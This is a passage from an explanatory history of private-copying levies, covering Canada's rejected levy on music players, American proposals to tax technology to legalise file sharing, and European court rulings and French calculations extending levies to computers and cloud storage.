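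The Board chose much lower amounts in December 2003, after receiving more than 1,500 submissions. It set the levy at $2 for a player with up to 1 gigabyte of memory, $15 for up to 10 gigabytes and $25 above that. One of its four members dissented. The majority reasoned that memory is a recording medium in any form, even inside a player. They acknowledged that some players contained the same hard disks as personal computers. But people bought music players to copy music, so the Board thought it could treat a disk in a player as a different kind of medium from an identical disk in a computer.

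The Federal Court of Appeal struck down this part of the tariff in December 2004. Its main objection was that the Board claimed to charge the memory but used the device to decide whether the levy applied and how much it should be. By the Board's own account, a disk became an audio medium only when someone built it into a music player, so it made little sense to say that it would "remain" one there. Judge Noël added that importers sold players, not loose memory, and that no one had regarded a tape recorder as a blank medium. Legislators had known in 1997 of foreign proposals to charge recorders and had limited the levy to media, so only Parliament could extend it to players.

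By then, the collective had collected nearly $4 million in levies on players, according to The Wire Report's *Devices, and not the memory within, are digital audio recorders* (2007). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The law firm Smart & Biggar noted that the ruling also cast doubt on whether consumers could legally store music on a player, because the 1997 law had legalised copying only onto media that the levy could cover.

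In 2007 the collective tried again, asking for a levy on the player itself. It proposed $5 for up to 1 gigabyte, $25 for up to 10, $50 for up to 30 and $75 above that. Opponents asked the Copyright Board of Canada to throw the request out, but the Board refused in *Private Copying 2008-2009* (2007). It treated the appeal court's remarks about players as a side comment because the first tariff had concerned only the memory inside them.

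Apple, Dell, Microsoft, SanDisk, Sony and the Retail Council appealed, and the court ruled for them in January 2008, the day after the hearing. Judge Sharlow (2008) held in a few paragraphs that the Board could not impose a levy on players or their built-in memory. The Canadian Recording Industry Association had intervened on Apple's side, even though record companies received part of the levy.

### The "iPod tax"

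The levy's income was falling quickly. Annie Morin, who chaired the collective, told a parliamentary committee in 2010 that she expected $10.6 million that year, about 60 percent less than in 2008 (*Evidence of meeting #6 for Bill C-32*, republished by openparliament.ca). Only blank CDs still brought in revenue. Morin said that Canadians copied 1.3 billion songs a year and that about 70 percent of the copies went onto digital players.

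On 16 March 2010 Charlie Angus, a former professional musician and an MP for the left-wing New Democrats, introduced a bill to extend the levy to players. The same day Carole Lavallée of the Bloc Québécois, which seeks independence for Quebec, asked the House of Commons heritage committee to recommend a similar change. The law professor Michael Geist (2010) reported that the committee split five to five, with the future prime minister Justin Trudeau in favour. The Conservative chair, Gary Schellenberger, broke the tie by voting for the levy, against his government's position, and explained that he had already endorsed the idea in a letter.

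The minority Conservative government attacked the plan at once. The Tyee (2010) quoted the industry minister, Tony Clement, calling it "nonsensical", while the heritage minister, James Moore, named it the "iTax". On 14 April the opposition parties passed Lavallée's non-binding motion in the House by 156 votes to 137. The motion needed Liberal votes, but The Wire Report's *Liberals vote in support of iPod levy* (2010) noted that the Liberals denied the levy was their policy.

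Neither the bill nor the motion gave the Board a rate, so no one knew how much a new levy would be, and each side chose a figure that suited its case.

| Who quoted it | Amount per device | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative ministers | Up to $75 | The collective's failed proposal of 2007 |
| The collective | $2 to $25 | The Board's tariff of 2003 |
| Angus | $2 to $5, perhaps $10 for large players | His recollection of the last court case |

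The collective had asked for $75 only on players with more than 30 gigabytes, and the Board had never approved it. In December 2010, however, the Government of Canada (2010) attributed the proposed rates to the Board and warned of "up to $75" on every MP3 player and smartphone. Angus understated the levy, since the Board had set it at $25 for large players. On the $270 iPod, $25 would have been 9 percent of the price and $75 would have been 28 percent. Ministers could also exclude types of media by regulation, so the government could have kept phones out of an extended levy.

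Clement and Moore delivered the December statement in an Ottawa shopping mall. Geist (2010), in *The No iPod Tax Press Conference*, described the two ministers in front of a record shop with students in "No iPod tax" T-shirts. The ministers claimed that the opposition's levy would reach all technology devices and even cars. Geist thought the government was trying to sell its own copyright bill by pointing out that it contained no such levy. The bill would let people copy music they had bought onto their players, with no payment to rightsholders.

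Supporters of the levy objected to the word "tax". The jazz singer Sophie Milman, who appeared beside Morin, told the committee that taxes go to the government while the levy goes to musicians. The Conservative MP Dean Del Mastro answered that buyers pay the same wherever the money ends up. Courts had drawn a distinction similar to Milman's, but Del Mastro better understood how buyers would see the charge. In a speech in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #24 of the 40th Parliament, 3rd session*, Angus quoted the *National Post*, usually critical of his party, calling the government's attack on new taxes "just dumb".

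The opponents' best argument was that hardly any pure music players were left. Del Mastro held up his phone, which also played music, to make this point to the committee. Morin replied that Apple's iPod advertisements showed people dancing, and that the Board could lower the rate to allow for other uses, as it did with CDs. Angus proposed to charge only devices that companies marketed as music players, which would exempt laptops. This would have protected computers and phones but tied the levy to another product that was losing ground to them. Angus estimated that his bill would raise $25 million a year at existing sales levels, and conceded that players might become obsolete and music might move to a "cloud". He saw the levy as help during the transition.

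The Liberals eventually offered musicians $35 million a year from public funds instead of a levy on devices. The Canadian Private Copying Collective welcomed the plan, but the Conservatives still linked the Liberals to the "iPod tax". In the spring of 2011 the Conservatives launched an election website about it. The advertising confused some voters. Godmere, writing in the student newspaper *The Sheaf*, described Canadians wondering whether the tax already existed. The Conservatives won a majority in May, and Geist (2011) thought this ended any prospect of the levy. Many other issues affected the election, so the result does not show how many votes the levy changed.

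The label remained in use after the proposal failed. *House of Commons Hansard #31 of the 41st Parliament, 1st session* (openparliament.ca, 2011) records the Conservative MP Mike Lake quoting the collective's old rates against the New Democrats in October 2011. In 2012 the government passed its copyright reform, including the exception that allowed private copies without payment. The collective had meanwhile applied for a levy on memory cards, which avoided the problem that had defeated it in court because they were removable. In October 2012 the cabinet used its power to exclude media from the levy and exempted microSD cards, the type that fits in phones.

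The Canadian levy still exists in 2026 but covers only blank CDs, which few people now use to copy music. Public funding has become far more important to Canadian culture. Geist says that in the 2026 federal budget, the government gave up on making internet platforms pay for culture and provided $1.5 billion of taxpayers' money instead.

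## Plans to tax equipment and internet access instead of policing file sharing, 1992 to 2008

While Canadians argued over music players, several American academics and activists proposed much broader charges on technology. Most were responding to Napster, a service launched in 1999 that let people copy songs from one another's computers, known as peer-to-peer file sharing. Record companies forced Napster to close in 2001, but its users moved to services that were harder to shut down. In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individuals, starting with 261 people. The reformers wanted to legalize file sharing and pay creators from a tax. Unlike the private copying exception, their plans would also have let people give copies to strangers. The reformers cared less about repaying each loss than about keeping music and film adequately funded.

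### Stallman's tape tax

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, published the earliest plan before Napster existed, in Wired's *The Right Way to Tax DAT* (1992). He wrote it while Congress was considering the Audio Home Recording Act. Stallman accepted the bill's charge on digital recorders and tapes and proposed no rate or revenue target of his own. He objected to the bill's limit on copying and to its division of the money, which by his count gave 57 percent to record companies and music publishers. He wanted to give all of the money to musicians and composers and let people copy as much as they liked.

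Because the US Constitution describes copyright as a means of promoting progress, Stallman concluded that a tape tax should be judged by how much new and varied music it produced. People who buy recordings pay record companies for distributing them, but someone who tapes a friend's album does not use that service. Musicians need enough income to spend their time on music. Paying a star another million adds little new music, because the star would have made the music anyway.

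Stallman therefore wanted each musician's share to grow more slowly than the number of copies once it passed a certain point. Surveyors would estimate that number by asking randomly chosen people to show what they had copied. They could also mail people memory cards to plug into their recorders and return anonymously.

The 1992 article contains no formula, but Stallman later suggested paying artists in proportion to the cube root of their popularity. Suppose the tax raises $1.1 million, and people copy a star's music a million times and the music of each of 100 minor artists 1,000 times. The star would receive $100,000 and each minor artist $10,000, compared with $1 million and $1,000 if payments were proportional to the number of copies.

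| | Copies | Payment in proportion to copies | Cube root of copies | Payment by cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star | 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Each minor artist | 1,000 | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |

A star with 1,000 times the audience of a minor artist now earns ten times as much, and the minor artists together get 91 percent of the money instead of 9 percent. No official has to decide whose music deserves support, which Stallman considered an advantage over government arts grants. A musician whom nobody copies gets nothing.

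A cube-root rule gives stars a reason to release music under several names. If this star released the same music under ten names, each with 100,000 copies, the total payment would rise from $100,000 to about $349,000. Whoever ran the system would have to find out who was behind each name, which would be unnecessary if payments were proportional to copies.

### Netanel's levy on anything file sharing makes more valuable

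The law professor Neil Netanel (2002) proposed a "Noncommercial Use Levy" on any consumer product or service whose value file sharing "substantially enhances". He described it in *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free P2P File-Swapping and Remixing*, a draft of an article published in 2003. The levy would have covered computers, which the primary-purpose test in the Audio Home Recording Act did not. A computer is worth more to someone who can fill it with free music, whatever its manufacturer designed it for. The levy would also have covered internet access, file-sharing software, CD burners, music players, video recorders and blank discs.

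In return, people could copy, share and remix any published music, film, text or image, as long as they labelled altered versions and did not sell the work or run advertising with it. Copyright owners could not use contracts or copy protection to prevent this. The plan excluded software. File-sharing companies would pay the levy and no longer risk lawsuits over what their users swapped.

Netanel left the rates to negotiation between the industries that would pay and those that would receive the money, with arbitration if they failed to agree. Each product's rate would depend on how much file sharing added to its value. To show what the levy might raise, he applied a flat 5.5 percent to American retail sales of about $42 billion, which came to $2.3 billion. A charge of $50 a year on 12.3 million students with university connections added $0.6 billion, for a total of just under $3 billion.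 Home computers made up nearly half of the sales. He assumed an average price of $1,000, so the levy on each computer would have been $55.

Netanel then compared the levy's proceeds with what copyright owners might lose. Americans spent about $21 billion a year on records and video rentals. Roughly half of that paid for manufacturing, transport and shops, which online distribution did not need, leaving $10.5 billion. The economist Stan Liebowitz had estimated that file sharing would replace no more than 20 percent of CD sales. Netanel applied that share to films as well and got a loss of $2.1 billion, well below the proceeds of the levy. He also argued that the levy did not have to match the loss, that it should help pay for new work, and that the industry had no right to protection from cheaper distribution.

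Under Netanel's plan, software would count downloads and, where possible, how often people later played the files, and copyright owners would receive money in proportion. He rejected extra support for less popular artists because it would invite lobbying over who qualified. He also opposed paying artists directly, because he expected that those who could reach listeners online would need record companies less and could negotiate better contracts. This now looks optimistic, given the small minimum share of streaming income that French performers receive.

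### Fisher's calculation

William Fisher, a Harvard law professor, wanted the government to replace much of copyright in music and film with a system of rewards. Owners would register each recording or film with the Copyright Office and receive a number to put in its file name. Anyone could download, share and alter the work for free. In *Promises to Keep*, Fisher (2004) considered paying creators the full value of their work to society, but thought this would cost far too much and draw too many people into entertainment. He instead proposed to begin by compensating copyright owners for what they would lose in the system's first year.

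| Step in Fisher's calculation | $ million |
|---|---|
| Record companies' US revenue from sales in 2000 | 7,350 |
| Expected loss, 20 percent | 1,470 |
| Minus manufacturing costs saved, 15 percent of the loss | −221 |
| Minus royalties on songs that the companies no longer owe | −145 |
| Record companies' net loss | 1,104 |
| Loss to owners of songs: 20 percent of $691 million from record sales and 5 percent of $292 million from radio | 153 |
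| Film studios' loss: 5 percent of $9,589 million from video, cable and pay-per-view | 479 |
| Total owed to copyright owners | 1,736 |
| Total to collect if administration takes 20 percent | 2,170 |
| The same total after inflation to 2004 | 2,389 |

Fisher described several of these figures as guesses, including the 5 percent for radio and film. His 20 percent for administration was deliberately cautious, since ASCAP, a large American collecting society, had spent 16 percent on overheads in 1998.

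Fisher would have preferred to raise the $2.4 billion through income tax, at an average of $27 for each of the 87 million households that paid it. This would be cheap to collect and would distort people's choices less than a charge on particular products. But he expected taxpayers to object to funding pornography or violent films. Supporters of a charge on equipment and connections could answer that people's payments went to what they themselves watched and heard. He therefore developed a technology tax as the more realistic option, drawing on Netanel's plan but taxing different things.

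| Sales to be charged, $ billion | Netanel (2001 sales) | Fisher (2004 forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Home computers | 20.0 | not charged |
| Dial-up internet | 10.4 | not charged |
| Broadband | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| Video cassette recorders and DVD players | 4.7 | not charged |
| Digital video recorders and their subscriptions | not charged | 1.5 |
| CD burners | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Music players | 0.5 | 0.6 |
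| Blank CDs | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 42.2 | 20.2 |

The government would have needed a tax of 11.8 percent to raise $2.389 billion from sales of $20.248 billion. Broadband made up four fifths of those sales, so Fisher's plan was mostly a tax on internet connections. If internet providers had passed on the full tax, the average broadband bill would have risen by $5.36 a month, or $64 a year. The average household was spending about $470 a year on recordings, films and subscriptions.

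Within each category, payments would depend on how often people played a work and, to some extent, on its length. If a recording reused other registered works, the owners of those works would get part of its income. For a film with the sex or violence cut out, Fisher suggested giving 75 percent to the owner of the original and 25 percent to the person who made the new version.

Compensating copyright owners for their losses could only be a temporary goal, because after some years nobody would know what they would have earned without file sharing. Fisher wanted the Copyright Office to move gradually from compensation to an earmarked tax that collected enough to "sustain a flourishing entertainment culture". The Office would increase the tax a little if the industry seemed short of money and lower it if the industry seemed to have more than enough. He calculated that the technology tax would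 cost the average household about $202 a year even if free distribution eventually replaced all sales of recordings and films.

### Baker's voucher

In *The Artistic Freedom Voucher*, the economist Dean Baker (2003) proposed giving every American adult about $100 a year to spend on creative work. The voucher would be a refundable tax credit, so people too poor to owe tax would get it too. The plan required no measurement of losses and no charge on technology. General taxation would cover its cost of about $20 billion a year, eight times the first-year cost of Fisher's system. Baker calculated that this could pay 500,000 writers, musicians, actors and other creators $40,000 each.

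People would enter a creator's registration number on their tax form, or pay the creator privately and claim the money back. They could also choose an organisation that supported, say, blues musicians or investigative reporters. The government would check registrations only for fraud, as it does with churches and charities.

Creators who took voucher money would lose copyright in anything they produced over the next five years or so, and everyone could copy that work freely. Baker reasoned that copyright and vouchers are both forms of government support, and that creators should not receive both. The waiting period would stop entertainment companies from using public money to build up new stars and then selling their work under copyright. Nobody would have to police this, because courts would refuse to enforce a copyright claimed too early.

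Baker argued that the vouchers would pay for themselves by saving the public between $28.6 billion and $65.5 billion a year. These estimates depend on how far free work would replace copyrighted work. He assumed, for example, that spending on music and films would fall by 20 to 60 percent. More than a third of the lower figure comes from an assumed 10 percent fall in advertising costs, which would reach the public only if companies lowered their prices.

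The $40,000 is an average. A singer with a million devoted fans could collect $100 million, because Baker's plan, unlike Stallman's, did not taper payments. But giving up copyright would cost a star far more than an unknown, so many stars would probably have stayed out. The blog downes.ca objected that an artist who received only a couple of hundred dollars in vouchers would still lose the right to earn money commercially. Baker's answer was that creators could choose either system and that most earned little from copyright. In Cato Unbound's *Artistic Freedom Vouchers* (2008), he repeated the proposal and doubted that voluntary payments could raise enough money.

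### What critics said, and the replies

Critics objected to a technology charge, as they had to the cassette levies, because it would make people who copied nothing pay for those who copied a lot. Netanel thought some of the non-copiers would start sharing files once they had paid for the right, and noted that consumers often prefer a flat fee to paying for each use. He also suggested charging broadband but not dial-up, setting higher rates for computers with more storage, and giving businesses a rebate. Rebates are harder to run than his proposal implies, given how few professional buyers benefit from the French ones. Netanel also proposed cheaper subscriptions for people who promised not to share copyrighted files. Internet providers would have had to trace files to catch those who broke the promise, which would have restored some of the surveillance that the levy was supposed to end.

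Fisher also conceded that the tax would lead some people who used broadband only for email and shopping to cancel it, and that some who used blank discs for backups would make fewer backups if each disc cost six cents more. Economists usually limit such effects by putting the highest tax on whatever people are least willing to give up, but Fisher pointed out that this would make necessities expensive and luxuries cheap.

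Counting downloads also made cheating easy, since a musician could program a computer to download the same song all day. Fisher had originally planned to ignore repeated downloads to the same internet address. The programmer Aaron Swartz persuaded him that this would fail, because MIT alone had 16.5 million addresses that a clever student could use. Even without cheating, downloads were a poor measure of listening. A study of about 8,000 songs downloaded by Oberlin College students in 1999 found that the students had stopped more than half of them before the end and had never played another tenth.

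Fisher proposed paying creators according to what a large sample of volunteers played. Software on their devices would report each song or film they finished, and the Copyright Office would discard the individual records every month. To limit cheating within the sample, the office could count at most three plays of a song per person per day. Most sceptics had asked only whether the government could levy the tax, so in *Accounting for Taste* McDaniel concentrated on how to divide the proceeds, and found fault with all the existing plans.

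Other reformers wanted listeners to vote on who got the money, which would also have shown how much they valued each artist. Fisher feared that people would reward good looks or politics. He cited the law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that if the National Rifle Association owned the copyright in a song about gun rights, its supporters could vote for it. Baker's voucher had the same weakness, since a political group could register as long as it produced some creative work.

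All of these plans would give the state a much larger role in setting creators' pay. Fisher admitted that the Copyright Office would set the total and divide it between music and film by a vague standard, under pressure from skilled lobbyists. He proposed court review and expected record companies and studios to lose influence as artists came to depend on them less. Officials would have no say over payments to individual artists. Netanel relied on negotiation to limit official power, and argued that copyright prices were not competitive either, because each owner has a monopoly. *Compulsory Licensing v. Private Negotiations in Peer-to-Peer File Sharing* was less hopeful. It reviewed earlier American schemes in which the law replaced the owner's permission with a fixed payment, and judged that they had done poorly at achieving their policy goals.

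Liebowitz, whose 20 percent estimate both Netanel and Fisher used, also opposed their approach. In *Alternative Copyright Systems*, Liebowitz (2003) pointed out that the amount of copying would depend on the new law. This was a serious problem for the calculations, because the 20 percent came from a period when file sharing was illegal and many people still had slow connections. Fisher expected the losses to grow and planned to raise the tax accordingly, so the first-year bill of $64 was a poor guide to what subscribers would eventually pay.

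Creators would also lose control over altered versions of their work. Fisher liked law professor James Boyle's suggestion that creators could keep that control by giving up a third of their payments. Fisher had no quick solution to the international problems. American taxpayers would pay French musicians whose songs they downloaded, but American musicians would get nothing from France unless it adopted a similar system. The United States would also have needed a change to the Berne Convention, at least for films.

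### The French vote of December 2005

France came closest to adopting such a plan. In December 2005 the National Assembly was debating a bill to implement the EU's 2001 copyright directive, including its legal protection for copy-protection technology. Late on 21 December, with most of the 577 members absent, it voted 30 to 28 to extend the private copying exception to files downloaded from the internet, provided rightsholders received payment. Socialists and some members of the governing conservative party backed the change against the government's wishes. They intended internet subscribers to pay a few euros a month for what became known as the "global licence".

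Consumer groups and two performers' societies, Adami and Spedidam, had campaigned for the global licence, which SACEM and the record and film producers opposed. Performers' guaranteed share of the existing levy may help explain the split among musicians. The licence would have replaced producers' power to refuse permission with a payment they did not control, just as they were trying to build paid download services.

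The government suspended the debate until March 2006. It first withdrew the amended article, then reinstated it after protests over the procedure, and the Assembly voted it down. The law France adopted that August protected copy-protection technology and left unauthorised file sharing illegal. In 2009 France set up an agency to warn people who kept sharing files.

American reformers had also lost ground. In June 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster, which strengthened copyright owners' position in private negotiations and gave them less reason to accept a tax instead. Proposals to charge for connections continued. Stallman later called for a tax on internet access, according to Mises Wire's *Stallman*, and the French activist Philippe Aigrain continued to argue for legal file sharing in a book of October 2008. He later expanded the book in English as *Sharing*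 and put the payment models online for readers to test. In January 2009 the Isle of Man proposed unlimited downloads for £1 a month but did not carry out the plan. A connection levy was proposed again in Britain in 2025.

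## How Europe extended levies to phones and computers, 2001 to 2026

Several European countries now charge levies on general-purpose computers, which American and Canadian law excluded from levies. A condition in the EU copyright directive of 2001 allows this, and the Court of Justice has since applied it to MP3 players, printers, memory cards and cloud storage. Germany has had an agreed levy on computers since 2014. In 2026 French rightsholders asked for a levy more than twice as high.

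### The 2001 directive and the Padawan case

When governments negotiated the directive, most members already had levies, while Britain and Ireland had none. As a compromise, the directive requires any country that allows private copying to ensure fair compensation, but it does not set an amount or require a levy. Its preamble describes possible harm to rightsholders as a useful criterion for setting compensation and adds that minimal harm may require no payment. Countries must also take account of technical locks, since a film that nobody can copy needs no compensation.

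The Spanish case began when the collecting society SGAE demanded the levy on blank discs and MP3 players that the company Padawan had sold between 2002 and 2004. Padawan refused to pay because Spain charged the levy on all such products, regardless of who bought them or why.

In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that fair compensation must mean the same thing in every EU country that allows private copying, and that it must be based on the harm to authors. Each country could still choose the form and level of the payment and who would finance it.

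The most important part of the ruling for makers of general-purpose machines was the presumption that private buyers make copies. It allowed a levy on any device with a copying function sold to consumers, even if copying was not its primary purpose. Only machines clearly reserved for professional use were exempt. In the United States, computers had been exempt from levies because copying was not their primary purpose.

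### From printers to cloud storage

In June 2013 the court ruled on computers in cases between VG Wort, the German collecting society for authors and publishers of texts, and manufacturers including Canon, Fujitsu and Hewlett-Packard. VG Wort wanted levies on printers and computers because people use them together to copy texts, although neither can copy a printed page alone. The court held that a country may charge levies on devices that do only part of the copying, as long as the total does not differ substantially from the levy on a single device that does all of it. If the levy on a photocopier were €30, for example, a country could not charge €30 each on a scanner, a computer and a printer for the same copying.

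The judges also held that a rightsholder's permission to copy does not affect the compensation, because permission has no legal effect when the law already allows the copy. This weakened the manufacturers' argument that buyers of licensed downloads pay twice if they also pay a levy on the device.

Two weeks later, in a case between Amazon and the Austrian society Austro-Mechana, the court accepted a system that charges a levy on every blank disc at its first sale and refunds professional users afterwards. Such a system is lawful only if sellers cannot easily tell private and professional buyers apart, and if refunds are effective and easy to get. French refunds reach only a small share of professional buyers, which shows how hard the refund condition is to meet. In 2016 the court raised the same concern about professional users in a case on Spain, which had begun paying rightsholders from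 the state budget.

Phones raised a different problem because many people rarely use them for copying. The Danish society Copydan claimed levies from Nokia on memory cards for phones. In March 2015 the court held that a country may impose a levy on a card even if copying is only a secondary function. If people use the card mainly for other things, the levy should be lower, and if the harm is minimal, the country may charge nothing. The court left each country to set its own threshold for minimal harm.

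Denmark imposed a levy on removable memory cards but not on the memory built into music players. The European court required it to treat the two alike unless it could justify the difference. A Canadian court had found this distinction decisive a decade earlier, but the European judges reasoned from the harm to rightsholders, which is the same whether or not the owner can remove the memory.

By 2022 many people kept their files in the cloud. Austro-Mechana sued Strato, a German company that sold online storage to Austrian customers. Strato objected that it had already paid a levy on its servers in Germany, and that its customers had paid one on the devices they uploaded from. The court ruled that saving a copy in the cloud for private use is still private copying, so rightsholders must receive compensation, but the cloud company need not pay it. A country may instead collect the money through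 levies on phones and other devices, provided that all the levies together do not exceed the harm to rightsholders. The French proposal of 2026 takes this approach, raising device levies to cover cloud copies.

In January 2026 the court ruled again on business buyers, in a German case called Bluechip. *Compte rendu de la séance du 12 février 2026* (2026), by the Commission copie privée, the French body that sets the tariff, summarises the ruling. German law makes manufacturers and importers pay the levy even when the final buyer is a business, unless they can show that the machines are clearly for uses other than private copying and that any private copying is minimal. The court accepted this rule. A self-employed person may use one laptop for both work and music, and a company's employees may copy things privately on its laptops.

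The seller must still have a practical way to avoid the levy. A written statement from the business buyer that nobody will use the machines for private copying can be enough, as long as a national body checks such statements. This lets manufacturers avoid the charge at the time of sale instead of waiting for a refund. The ruling also helps collecting societies, because a computer is not exempt merely because a company buys it.

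### Offline copies in streaming apps

The April 2026 ruling on songs and films saved inside streaming apps limited what levies can cover. Two Dutch levy bodies, one that negotiates rates and one that collects the money, wanted computer makers, including HP and Dell, to pay for such copies. A court in The Hague agreed with them, an appeal court did not, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. Rees (2025) reported in *Spotify, Netflix… Quand le gouvernement tente de taxer la consommation hors connexion* that the French government intervened to argue for the levy.

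The court argued mainly that the private copying exception covers only reproduction, which copyright law treats separately from making a work available to the public. A streaming service makes works available because anyone can subscribe and choose when and where to watch or listen. The court considered the offline function part of that service, even though it stores a file on the subscriber's phone.

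The judges also explained what should happen if the Dutch court still considered the file a reproduction. To qualify as a private copy, it must be made by a person, or by someone else on their behalf, from a source that person can lawfully use, and the person must then control it. With an offline copy, the service holds the source, makes the copy and encrypts it. The subscriber cannot move the file out of the app and may lose it when the subscription ends.

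Control over the copy explains why a licence mattered in 2026 when it had not in 2013. Someone who controls a copy can keep using it whatever the rightsholder wants, so only a levy can compensate for the harm. With an offline copy, technical locks leave the rightsholder in control, and the licence fee may even depend on how often people play the copy. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception* (Golunova, 2026) notes that the court therefore treated these licences as part of a work's normal exploitation. The copyright scholar Séverine Dusollier told Courthouse News that the court had also rejected the idea that users have a right to make private copies.

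The ruling may also affect television set-top boxes. Many encrypt recordings, prevent customers from exporting them and cut off access when the subscription ends. Wolters Kluwer points out that such recordings may not be private copies either, although some EU countries charge levies on the boxes.

### Germany's agreement on computers

In Germany the dispute over computers began long before the 2013 ruling. VG Wort had asked for €30 per computer, and in December 2004 a Munich court awarded it €12 in a test case against Fujitsu Siemens. The dispute then went through Germany's highest courts and the Court of Justice. In July 2014 the Federal Supreme Court decided that the older German law covered computers.

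By then Germany's Parliament no longer set the levy amounts. Since 2008, collecting societies and manufacturers' associations have negotiated them, based on surveys of how much people use each type of device for copying. They must also consider features such as storage capacity, and the levy must be reasonable in relation to the device's price. If the negotiations fail, an arbitration board and then the courts can decide.

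In early 2014 the ZPÜ, which collects device levies for the German societies, and Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, agreed on amounts for computers sold since 2011. Companies that joined the agreement got a 20 percent discount.

| Type of computer | Standard tariff | Companies in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | €13.19 | €10.55 |
| Business | €4.00 | €3.20 |

Under the agreement, a company that sold 100,000 consumer computers and 50,000 business computers would owe €1,055,000 for the consumer computers and €160,000 for the business computers. The lower business rate allows for some private copying on work computers without requiring anyone to inspect them. It also makes companies whose employees copy nothing contribute a little, unless they can prove that no copying takes place.

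The amounts seem to have changed little since. In April 2026 AFNUM, a French trade body for electronics manufacturers, put the German levy on a laptop at €10 before VAT and said Belgium and Italy charge nothing on laptops.

### How the French calculate a levy for a laptop

France had long imposed levies on phones and tablets but not on computers. Commission copie privée (2025) recorded in December that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had hinted that the tariffs were becoming obsolete because people's habits had changed. The commission planned to revise them and to consider a levy on computers.

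In 2011 the Conseil d'État held that the levy should raise about as much as rightsholders would receive if everyone who made a copy could pay for it individually. Rightsholders still estimate that payment for each copy at 15 percent of what they earn from a sale, on the grounds that a copy is worth less than an original.

The average download price of a film on Apple and Canal Plus was €14.17 before VAT, of which rightsholders received three quarters, or €10.63. The calculation assumes that a film lasts an hour and a half, so this comes to €7.08 an hour, and 15 percent of that gives the proposed value of €1.063 for each hour copied. For a book, the calculation lowers the average price of €11.89 to €6.65 to allow for paperbacks and digital editions, and allots 40 percent of that to rightsholders. Taking 15 percent of the rightsholders' share and adjusting for inflation gives a value of €0.41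 for each book copied.

The number of copies comes from surveys. In February 2025, the commission heard the polling firm CSA's full results for new laptops (Commission copie privée, 2025). The commission counts two years of copying for a new device. The table below applies the values that rightsholders proposed in 2026 to a hypothetical laptop owner.

| Works copied in two years | Value of each | Total |
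|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of music | €1.443 | €14.43 |
| 8 hours of films | €1.063 | €8.50 |
| 100 images | €0.035 | €3.50 |
| 7 books | €0.41 | €2.87 |
| Total | | €29.30 |

The rightsholders calculated almost the same amount for an average laptop, €29.20. Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 15 avril 2026* (2026) records that they presented this figure in April and proposed a levy of €30 before VAT. The calculation counts only copied works, so it needs no separate deduction for the space that holds family photos, software or office documents. It also excludes offline copies in streaming apps.

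Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026) sets the levy on a new phone at €0.50 for up to 135 megabytes of storage and €1.50 for the next band, with higher rates for phones with more storage. The new survey again found that people whose phones had more storage made more copies. Owners of phones with up to 64 gigabytes made about two thirds of the average number of copies, while owners of phones with more than 128 gigabytes made 44 percent more than the average.

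The survey found more copying on laptops with little storage than on those with a medium amount. Rightsholders therefore proposed a single rate for laptops, which would also be easier for sellers to declare. Le Guen, who represents importers through the trade body SECIMAVI, objected that a cheap Chromebook would carry the same levy as an expensive machine.

Rightsholders proposed €24 for desktops, on which people copy less. They took 40 percent off both rates for refurbished computers, which have fewer years of use left. They compared each levy with the average price of the device. The €30 laptop levy was 3.87 percent of the average laptop price of €775, but that price included VAT and the levy did not. With VAT at 20 percent, the levy would be €36, or 4.6 percent.

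Computers bought for professional use need to be exempt from the levy or eligible for a refund. France already refunds buyers who sign a declaration of professional use and show that they have told their staff about it. Copie France and manufacturers are also negotiating contracts that would exempt certain categories of computer from the start. Pierre-Jean Benghozi, the commission's expert, reported that both sides favoured including computers, with an exemption for professional ones, so manufacturers objected less to the levy itself than to how it was calculated.

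### What a copy is worth when most people stream

The proposed value of copied music had risen by 87 percent since 2012, from €0.773 to €1.443 an hour. Rightsholders attributed the rise to inflation and the return of vinyl. In 2012 they had based the value on downloads, which they expected to dominate sales. By 2024, downloads made up less than 5 percent of music sales, and vinyl records brought in more than half of sales revenue. The commission's chairman, Thomas Andrieu, was surprised to hear the return of vinyl described as the main event in the music market since 2011, and suggested that streaming might matter more.

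Rightsholders also presented a survey to show that their values were reasonable. In July 2025, the polling firm Médiamétrie had asked 1,000 owners of phones, computers and tablets what they would pay to copy various works. The average for a song was €1.69, more than the €1.48 it cost to buy one in France. But 39 percent answered zero, and 154 people answered more than €5, which the pollsters counted as €5. Le Guen argued that the median would represent people better than an average that a few high answers had pushed up. The survey served only as a check on the proposed values, and a weak one, because few people would pay more for a copy than for the original.

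Manufacturers wanted the calculation to include income from streaming, which would lower the value of a copy. Copie France's Van der Puyl compared this to pricing a holiday home by averaging house prices with rents. Someone who copies a song keeps it, so in his view only sales are a fair comparison. Le Guen replied that listeners choose between buying a song and streaming it, just as people who need a home choose between buying and renting.

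Le Guen's argument is the better guide to harm, because someone who copies a song they would otherwise have streamed has not deprived anyone of a vinyl sale. Van der Puyl's is closer to the Conseil d'État's standard, which is based on what people would pay for the copies they make. The next day, the Court of Justice's ruling on offline copies gave him some support by treating streaming as a different kind of use from private copying. Both sides accepted that streaming had reduced the copying of music and films, though Van der Puyl said it had not reduced the copying of texts and images.

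### Counting copies in the cloud

Cloud copies had the largest effect on the proposed tariff. Benghozi calculated that including them would raise it by 40 percent. Rightsholders wanted to count works that people first saved in the cloud from a lawful source, but not files they moved there from a phone, because the survey had already counted those copies. They then adjusted the number for the shares of owners who use cloud storage at all, who have switched it on for the device in question, and who use it for each type of work.

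Manufacturers answered that French law does not provide for a levy on cloud copies, and that the cloud is a subscription service whose copies may disappear when a free trial ends. They doubted that the CSA survey could measure cloud copying accurately, and objected that automatic backups create extra copies that nobody deliberately makes. Copie France's Guez replied that the Court of Justice had already refused to treat backups differently from other copies.

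The Strato ruling supports counting cloud copies in principle, but a country must still show that its levy matches the harm. Leaving out files that people move from their phones helps it do so. The survey is weaker evidence, because people may not know which files their phones uploaded automatically.

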